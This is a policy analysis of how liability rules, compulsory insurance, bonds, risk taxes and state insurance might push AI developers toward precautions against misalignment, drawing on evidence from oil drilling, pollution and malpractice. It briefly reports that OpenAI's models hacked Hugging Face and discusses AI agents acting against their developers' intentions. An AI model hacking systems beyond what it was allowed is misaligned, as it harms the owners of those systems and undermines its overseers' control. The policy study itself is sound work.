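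Large AI developers can't buy much insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not pay the full amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

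Specialist insurers offer even less. Armilla, which sells policies backed by Lloyd's of London syndicates, covers up to $25 million per customer for failures such as inaccurate output. AIUC covers up to $50 million and requires customers to meet its safety standard for AI agents, with outside evaluations every quarter. A compulsory scheme would need the same kind of inspection on a much larger scale.

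Weil's 2024 figure of about $10 billion was the usual ceiling for liability insurance in general. For frontier AI developers, CSIS now puts the visible ceiling in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. At $300 million of cover, the $20 million precaution would save a developer $1.5 million in premiums. The cover would have to be more than 13 times that size for the premium savings to exceed the precaution's cost.

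No developer could buy $10 billion of cover today, so a law requiring it would amount to a ban. If lawmakers required only as much cover as insurers now offer, developers who dismiss the risk would pay a small premium and carry on as before. Lawmakers could start with a low requirement and raise it as insurers gained experience, but in the meantime these developers would not take the precaution.

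The main reason for the low ceiling is that a single defect in a model used by thousands of businesses could make all of them claim at once. Insurance depends on most policyholders not claiming in the same year, so that their premiums can pay for the few who do. Insurers also struggle to see what their customers do with AI. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's, insurers described themselves as "remote to insureds' use of AI". The most capable models are harder still to judge because access to them is often restricted.

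Insurers who added the exclusions were mostly reacting to lawsuits over things like copyright, false statements and chatbots' effects on users, so the exclusions don't confirm Weil's expectation that insurers take misalignment more seriously than developers do. In July 2026, 11 days before OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face, the body that writes standard policy wording confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. That is better evidence of caution about autonomous systems, though it doesn't show what price insurers would put on the risk.

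Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law, think these worries will prove exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. Insurers also have a commercial reason to want such a market. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) predicts that AI will shrink traditional markets such as car insurance while creating demand for cover against the actions of AI agents. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers may be just as slow to price misalignment risk.

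### The lesson of cyber insurance

A large insurance market might still do little for safety. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draw this conclusion partly from the history of cyber insurance. Insurers competed by offering low prices and broad cover rather than by demanding good security. Their checks on customers were shallow and inconsistently enforced. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals behind the attacks.

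This is the strongest evidence against using insurance to correct a developer's beliefs, because cyberattacks should have been the easier case. They happen often, so insurers had plenty of claims to learn from, and hardly any of their customers denied that the risk was real. For misalignment, insurers would have far fewer losses to study, and their customers would resent being questioned about the risk.

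Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more favourable account, crediting nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard. This suggests that insurers can spread a cheap precaution that already exists and is easy to check. The example gives less reason to think they can get developers to delay a release or find a new method for controlling AI systems.

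CSIS accepts most of the criticism but blames missing information. Cyber insurers never pooled their incident data or developed ways to see inside their customers' systems, so CSIS wants governments to build an incident database and license independent bodies to check AI systems. CSIS's sponsor, Fathom, designed the licensing scheme, but the database has support from both sides of the argument, as Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standardised incident data. The database would help an insurer that is willing to learn from it, but not one that expects to win customers by undercutting its competitors.

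Trout (2025) gives a fuller reply in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He works for AIUC, so he has an interest in the answer, but he agrees that insurance sometimes makes harm more likely. He compares the care that insurers induce through inspections, discounts and conditions with the care that policyholders stop taking because someone else will pay. He argues that insurers do the most good where the policyholder would otherwise have been far too careless. He expects such carelessness about catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, partly because he thinks AI founders are overconfident.

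His proposed mandate would cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage a few large developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. A single insurer would stop developers from shopping around for the lowest estimate. In a mutual, members that worried about misalignment would also have a reason to charge a dismissive member more, since they would share the cost of its accidents. However, the members would control the premiums, so if most of them dismissed the risk, the premiums would not reflect it.

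Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns and uses to insure only itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives. A captive would defeat the purpose of the requirement for a dismissive developer, because the developer would set its own premium and pay it to itself.

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist give an older and more encouraging precedent, the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. Fires were common and everyone accepted that they were a danger, so fire insurers had two advantages that a misalignment insurer would lack at the start.

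### Other ways to charge in advance

Lawmakers could instead require a bond, a deposit that the developer would make before release and get back after some years without an accident. An agency would set the amount, but the developer would still judge its own chance of losing the deposit, and a dismissive developer would expect to get it all back. If tying up $10 billion cost the developer $200 million a year in lost returns, that might stop a release, but the developer would lose the same amount whether or not it took the precaution. The agency could fix this by requiring a smaller deposit from developers that took the precaution.

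Outside investors who buy a catastrophe bond receive interest for taking on a risk and lose their investment if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. If a developer had to issue $10 billion of them, investors who put the risk at 1% would want about $100 million for bearing it. The $10 billion would be set aside from the start, so victims' compensation wouldn't depend on anyone's solvency.

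But the investors willing to buy the bond would set its price, and those who think misalignment is science fiction would accept the lowest interest. The bond would also need a precise definition of the disaster. An earthquake can be defined by its magnitude, but lawyers could argue for years about whether an AI system had acted against its developer's intentions.

A tax on risky models would not require a willing insurer or investor. The government would estimate the risk, and the developer would have to pay the tax regardless of its own beliefs about the risk. A tax of $100 million that fell to $50 million with the precaution would work the same way as the accurate insurer's premium. But tax authorities prefer things that are easy to measure, such as the amount of computing used in training, and a tax on computing alone would give developers no reason to test a model more carefully. Trout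 finds this defect in the fees that nuclear operators paid for the government's protection, which depended only on a reactor's maximum power. A tax also would not compensate victims unless the government set the revenue aside for them.

Trout's 2024 proposal is closer to this tax than to ordinary insurance. The state would insure developers against risks too large for any private insurer to cover, and charge them a fee for each training run above a threshold of "effective compute", which is the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be. In a regular survey, experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate how likely each kind was.

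The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people for honest answers when nobody can check the truth. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts put the risk above 1%, but the group expected only 15% to do so, the people who gave that answer would earn more. Honesty is each expert's best strategy if they expect nearly everyone else to be honest.

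Developers would still want to lower their own fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its fee. Most respondents would be independent experts. The state would reward whistleblowers and fine experts who coordinated their answers.

If the survey gave a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the fee would be $10 million per training run. A dismissive developer would pay it in advance, even if it expected no accident, near miss or lawsuit. This is an advantage over Weil's punitive damages, and Trout also expects much less litigation.

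The survey rewards experts for answering honestly, but their honest answers can still be wrong. Huang and Hubinger might truthfully answer 0% and more than 10%, and there are no past catastrophes to show whose answer is closer. The agency's estimate would depend heavily on whom it asked and how it combined the answers. If the experts agreed on the one-in-a-million chance of extinction in Weil's example, the fee would be $80 billion, which few companies could pay. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

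The fee might also fail to reward precautions. In Trout's sample question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing. Unless the survey also covered particular precautions, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one, which is Trout's complaint about the nuclear fees. He mentions individual fees, but those would require the experts to know what precautions each developer had taken.

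Trout would spend the fees on safety research that developers choose, and the government would add more money to a project when more developers contributed. Under his formula, if four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, but it would add nothing if a single developer gave $4 million. Even a developer that saw no danger might contribute, because research that reassured the experts would lower its fee. That developer might, however, favour reassuring research even when other research would be more useful.

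Private and state insurance could also be combined. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the AIUC-led report, suggests that private companies cover the first layers of a catastrophic loss and the government covers the rest, in exchange for security requirements, transparency or a share of the premiums. The developer's incentive to take precautions would depend heavily on what the government charges for its layer. If a private insurer covered only the first $500 million and the government covered the rest for nothing, the $20 million precaution would save the developer just $2.5 million. According to CSIS, the AIUC-led report also warns that the federal programme for terrorism insurance works in practice as a subsidy.

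Each of these charges gives developers something to lobby for and, unless the law treats related companies as one, a reason to split up.

| Charge | Whose estimate sets the price | What a developer might lobby for | What it might gain by splitting up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer's | Less cover, or permission to use a captive | Less cover for each part, if the requirement depends on company size |
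| Posted bond | An agency's for the size, the developer's for the chance of losing it | A smaller deposit | Only one part's deposit is at risk |
| Catastrophe bond | The investors' | A narrower definition of disaster | Smaller bonds for each part |
| Tax on risky models | The government's | Lower rates and exemptions | Each model stays below the taxable size |
| Trout's state insurance | The surveyed experts' | A more sympathetic panel | Each training run stays below the threshold |

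A developer could also move abroad. A country that wanted to attract AI companies could require less insurance, and a system trained there could still hurt people elsewhere. Governments could partly solve this problem by adapting a practice from shipping. Nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers without liability insurance, wherever their owners live. In 2012, the United States and its European allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off access to that insurance. Governments could similarly forbid cloud companies to rent chips to uninsured developers, and businesses to buy from them. These bans would not affect a developer that owned its chips and sold only in its new country.

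## Checking whether liability changes behaviour

A developer that moves abroad to escape a liability rule has changed its behaviour without making anyone safer. Any test of whether a rule worked therefore has to separate precaution from evasion. Evasion here means any step that lowers what a company expects to pay without lowering the harm it is likely to cause.

When accidents are rare, counting them is too slow a way to judge a liability rule. If ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $10 billion accident, the public can expect about one such accident per decade. If a rule halved that risk, there would be about one every two decades, and it would take well over a century of records to be reasonably sure of the difference. In the meantime, researchers have to judge the rule by what developers do.

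### Telling precaution from evasion

The same announcement can accompany either one, so the details matter.

| What changes | Sign of precaution | Sign of evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | The developer uses a delay to test and fix the system | It avoids the country with the strict rule and releases on schedule elsewhere |
| Testing | A bad result can stop a release | Lawyers control the results and the release date never moves |
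| Agents' permissions | Agents lose access to payments or outside computers | New terms of service forbid harmful use, but agents keep the same access |
| Written warnings | Staff write more memos and managers act on them | Staff raise the same worries, but only out loud |
| Money | The safety budget grows | Assets move to a parent company or secure new loans |

Legal spending alone does not show whether liability has made a company more careful, because a company must defend itself against lawsuits either way. Rising legal spending looks more like evasion if the safety budget shrinks at the same time.

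Incident reports are the easiest evidence to misread, because the number of reports can fall while the number of incidents rises. Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents in the year before a rule takes effect and eight in the year after. In each year, outsiders such as the owners of hacked computers independently find ten incidents. The developer reported eight of the ten found in the first year, but only two of the ten found in the second. If the incidents outsiders found are a fair sample of all incidents, the developer reported about 80% of its incidents before the rule and 20% after it. The true number of incidents therefore rose from about 25 to about 40.

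Medicine has the same problem. Hyman and Silver's *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* describes it as conventional wisdom among patient safety advocates that malpractice suits encourage doctors and hospitals to hide their mistakes. If they do, a hospital's own error reports are a poor measure of whether lawsuits make it safer.

### Texas drillers who had to post bonds

The best field evidence that a financial requirement can reduce accidents comes from oil and gas. In 2001, Texas passed a law that made producers post a bond or buy insurance against environmental damage they might otherwise avoid paying for by going bankrupt. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state had assigned the renewal months, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could compare companies that already had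 to comply with similar companies that didn't yet.

Many small producers left the industry. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that 9.2% of producers left in the year before the requirement and 14.9% in the year it took effect. Among the smallest fifth, the share rose from 16.5% to 28.3%, while among the largest fifth it barely changed. The smaller companies that stayed produced about 5% less.

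The environmental effects were large. Companies that left the industry abandoned 65% fewer unplugged wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69%.

The blowout figure is the least certain. Boomhower could not match blowouts to individual companies, so the paper compares the whole state before and after the law, and anything else that changed in Texas at the time could have contributed. The state's other rule changes in those two years were mostly procedural, so they are an unlikely cause. With Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall is 51%, but the standard error is large enough that the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to nearly 100%.

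Some of the improvement came from companies changing their habits and some from careless companies leaving the market. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set premiums partly by a driller's safety record, and the small drillers with the worst environmental records left. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

Boomhower's study tests whether ability to pay affects behaviour, and explains the results by arguing that small drillers knew the risks and expected bankruptcy to protect them. But drillers who thought blowouts happened only to other people would also have had to find an insurer and would have quit if the premium was too high, so the data can't distinguish between the two kinds of driller. This is mildly encouraging for compulsory insurance, since the requirement worked without anyone having to find out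 what the drillers believed. However, it depended on insurers being able to look up thousands of companies' past violations, and nobody has a similar record for misalignment.

### Parent companies and hazardous subsidiaries

In 1998, the Supreme Court's *Bestfoods* ruling limited when a parent company pays for its subsidiary's pollution, which allowed researchers to study the opposite change, a weakening of liability. Before the ruling, federal courts in some regions had made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to control it. Courts elsewhere already used a narrower test, so the ruling changed little for plants there.

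In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003, using emissions data that companies report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the other plants.

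They then asked why, and found that output and employment did not measurably change, so the plants weren't just busier. The plants became 15–17% less likely to change their production processes in ways that reduce pollution, such as by modifying equipment. Their use of cheaper measures, such as better record keeping, did not change. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where a parent's protection from liability matters most.

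This is good evidence that companies cut back on costly precautions when they have less to lose. It also shows how to look for precautions directly, since emissions alone couldn't have shown whether the plants had grown or become careless. The companies reported their own emissions, but they had little reason to understate them because they could be penalised for false reports but not for high emissions.

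Akey and Appel test ability to pay, specifically whose assets are at stake. They compare plants owned by the same parent company, which share top management and presumably the same view of how dangerous the chemicals are. That makes the result more convincing, but it also means the study can't show how liability affects managers who misjudge the danger.

Companies can also hand dangerous work to somebody else. When a hazard causes disease many years after exposure, as workplace carcinogens do, a small company can do the work, pay out its profits and close before anyone falls ill. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied such hazards by analysing the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They link the changes in liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky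 sectors.

Their study also tests ability to pay, but less directly. They observed small firms appearing but did not observe large firms handing work to them. Economists have since shown that greater liability can attract new firms through ordinary market forces, even if every firm can pay its debts. An increase in small firms in a dangerous industry is therefore a reason to suspect evasion of liability, but does not prove it.

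Individual cases show that companies do sometimes pass hazardous work to small firms that can't pay the resulting penalties. In 1973, Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two of its former employees. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) recounts that pesticide dust covered the plant's floor and that fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32.

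NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a more recent study, which tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. An idle well that had changed hands was 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than one that had kept the same owner, and wells that went to small firms were especially unlikely to have been plugged. Some sales have an innocent purpose, because a small firm with low costs can keep a poor well running profitably. Researchers studying AI developers would face the same ambiguity if a laboratory sold an old model to a start-up. They could check whether the buyer keeps monitoring the model and has enough money or insurance to pay for an accident.

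### Evidence on the fault standard

Alberini and Austin mainly studied whether strict liability prevents more pollution than negligence does. American states have their own clean-up laws for toxic sites that the federal programme doesn't cover. Under these laws, 27 states imposed strict liability in 1987 and 40 did by 1995, while the rest relied on negligence. Alberini and Austin compared the severity of chemical spills across states and years.

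Strict liability was followed by less serious spills once Alberini and Austin modelled the states' choice of rule. Before that adjustment, it seemed to bring no improvement, apparently because states with worse spills were more likely to adopt it. In the version published in 2002, they report that strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of releases, but that smaller firms had more releases in strict liability states. The benefit of a stricter standard therefore seems to depend partly on firms' ability to pay.

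The finding is weaker than the Texas evidence because it depends on a statistical model of why states pass laws. The study also measures only what state law added to the federal clean-up law, which was already strict and applied in every state. But the bias it identifies is relevant to AI, because legislatures will probably pass liability laws after bad incidents, in the places that suffered them, and a simple comparison will then make the laws look useless or harmful.

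Medical malpractice is the most studied part of tort law, and the results are discouraging. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals provide better care when they face more legal risk. Of the 20 studies of patient deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of hospital readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. In obstetrics, nine studies found no link and seven found limited evidence of one.

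Most of these studies compare doctors who face stronger and weaker threats of liability, for example because of caps on damages or differences in insurance premiums. They don't compare negligence with strict liability. Unlike developers who dismiss misalignment risk, doctors hardly doubt that patients can come to harm. Most doctors also carry insurance, so ability to pay isn't the main problem. That insurance may help explain the weak results, because premiums in the United States depend mainly on a doctor's specialty and location, and a careful surgeon pays about as much as a careless one. The same problem arises for an AI developer whose insurer can't observe its precautions.

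Later work gives somewhat more support for deterrence. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that hospitals had more preventable adverse events after five states capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. According to Jotwell, which publishes short reviews of legal scholarship, the states were Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Texas and South Carolina, and after nearly a dozen attempts, researchers still disagree about whether tort law makes drivers more careful.

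The malpractice study *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* tests the fault standard using differences in how states define negligence for doctors. Treatment seemed to improve when a state raised the quality of care it expected, but did not seem to get worse when a state lowered it. Perhaps doctors who have learned a better practice keep using it. If AI developers behave the same way, a law that names a specific test could have lasting effects. However, the doctors had a known better practice to copy, and AI developers may not.

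### Overconfident executives

None of these studies identifies injurers who underestimate a danger, and there seems to be no field study of how such people respond to liability for accidents. The nearest evidence is about chief executives who are too optimistic about their own companies.

*Executive overconfidence and securities class actions* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, 2018) used American company data from 1996 to 2012. It classed chief executives as overconfident if they kept stock options they could have cashed in at a large profit. Since executives already depend on their company for their salary and career, keeping the options suggests unusual faith in its future. In a typical year, shareholders filed suits over misleading statements against about 4.5% of companies without an overconfident chief executive. The rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher, or roughly a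 third, at companies with one.

All these companies faced the threat of a lawsuit, but those with overconfident chief executives still got into more legal trouble, as one would expect if optimists discount the threat. After a lawsuit, however, these executives showed fewer signs of overconfidence and created less legal risk. Their companies were also less likely to choose an overconfident successor.

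That could mean that being sued corrects a mistaken belief, which would support the case for liability. It could also be partly an effect of the measure, because share prices often fall around a lawsuit, leaving fewer executives with very profitable options to hold. Banerjee and colleagues report that their results hold after adjusting for share performance, but companies that shareholders sue may also have been having an unusually bad year and would have returned to more typical behaviour anyway.

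They also studied the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which, with new stock exchange rules, required most of a company's directors to be independent. Before the Act, overconfidence made lawsuits more likely only at companies that didn't already meet its main requirements. After the Act, the effect shrank at those companies. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2014) also found, in *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, that overconfident chief executives took fewer risks after the Act. This suggests that an optimist may respond better to people who can say no than to the prospect of damages. But the Act also made chief executives sign the accounts personally, so fear of punishment may explain some of the change.

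This research tests mistaken beliefs about profits rather than accidents, and the victims were investors. A developer who is wrong about misalignment may see nothing unusual for a long time, whereas an executive who is wrong about next year's sales finds out next year.

### What AI companies have done under legal pressure

AI companies have changed their products after lawsuits, most visibly in cases about chatbots and minors. Character.AI announced new protections for young users when Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024, and more when other families sued that December. In October 2025, it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This was a real precaution, because the company gave up users to remove the feature that the families blamed.

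But the change is hard to attribute to the lawsuits alone. The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them in October. Two senators proposed banning them for minors the day before Character.AI's announcement. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators.

OpenAI's response was faster. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. Within about a week, OpenAI promised parental controls, and it released them at the end of September. The timing suggests that the lawsuit prompted the controls, but the family's story was also on front pages around the world, and OpenAI may have acted to avoid losing parents as customers. In court, the company argued that the teenager had broken its terms of use. A company can improve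 its product while denying responsibility, so neither the controls nor the defence shows by itself whether liability made OpenAI more careful.

Meta provides a rough comparison. Also in August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within weeks, Meta said it was training the chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. No lawsuit by an injured family prompted the change, although Meta was already fighting many cases about children and social media. If publicity prompted Meta's change, it could also have prompted the other companies' changes.

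These cases are also a poor guide to how a dismissive developer would treat misalignment. Millions of teenagers used the chatbots, the conversations were on record, and grieving parents could describe what had happened. An executive who thinks an AI takeover is science fiction can easily believe that a chatbot can upset a vulnerable child. Liability for frequent and visible harms gives such a developer a reason to act on a risk it already accepts, whereas the harms it disputes are rare or have never happened.

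Securities filings might seem to offer better evidence of what companies expect. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the filing's risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public.

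Liability explains some of that length. Investors who lose money can sue a company that left out an important risk, and a written warning is a good defence. So the law has changed what Anthropic writes, but a warning to shareholders protects the company rather than the public. A developer that privately dismissed misalignment risk might include the same paragraph on its lawyers' advice.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the filing warns extra safety testing could hurt the company's competitive position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes extinction risk seriously, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The filing was written for investors, which may explain its tone. Even so, if a developer known for worrying about misalignment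 presents precaution to shareholders as a business risk, it probably still fears competitors more than liability.

Companies' positions on liability bills are also somewhat informative. In 2026, OpenAI supported the Illinois bill that would shield developers from claims over very large harms, and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI may have supported the bill because it sees some chance of needing the shield, or because it wanted one predictable rule instead of many. Anthropic's opposition suited its reputation for caution.

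Opposition to liability is also a poor guide to what a developer believes about the risk. LeCun campaigned against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophes, even though he thought the catastrophes would never happen. He feared the bill's effect on open models and research. A developer who dismisses the risk can respond strongly to the nuisance of a liability rule while ignoring the danger it addresses, and lobbying is one of the cheaper responses.

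### A test that would settle more

A better test would be to record developers' beliefs before a liability rule exists and then see whether their precautions change. Researchers could ask executives and senior engineers how likely it is that one of their AI agents will do $10 million of harm to third parties within two years. They would have to ask in confidence to get honest answers.

The researchers would also track precautions that outsiders can verify, for at least two years before and after the rule. They could record how many days pass between the end of training and release, which outside evaluators a developer gives access to, and whether its agents can make payments without a person's approval.

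If liability works through the developer's own forecast, a strict liability rule should lead worried developers to test for longer and have little effect on dismissive ones. If compulsory insurance replaces the developer's forecast with the insurer's, dismissive developers should start to catch up on testing when the requirement takes effect. If both groups respond equally to liability alone, then either dismissive developers are less sure than they sound or they fear lawsuits for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Asking developers separately how likely they think they are to be sued would help to distinguish these explanations.

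The main obstacle is the small number of frontier developers. Ten companies differ in wealth, customers and openness as well as in beliefs, and one incident like the Hugging Face hack could alarm them all at once. They also sell the same models almost everywhere, so there may be no comparison group like Louisiana.

The EU's new product liability rules offer a partial solution. They cover injuries to individuals but not a business's losses, so researchers could compare the consumer and business versions of the same developer's agents, much as Akey and Appel compared plants with the same parent. If the rules change behaviour, the consumer version should gain more safeguards than the business version after December 2026, and the difference should be larger at developers that thought harm likely. The comparison would miss any precaution taken in training, since both versions usually run on the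 same model.

An insurer could run a cleaner experiment with the many smaller companies that build agents on other developers' models. Suppose it insures 400 of them and first asks each to estimate its own risk. It then offers a random half of them a premium discount for using a monitoring tool, with the discount worth more than the tool costs. If the most dismissive companies accept as often as the worried ones, that would be direct evidence that a financial incentive can lead companies to take a precaution even when they don't believe the risk is serious. The result might not extend beyond cheap tools, because a frontier developer deciding whether to hold back a model for a year has far more to lose by being careful.
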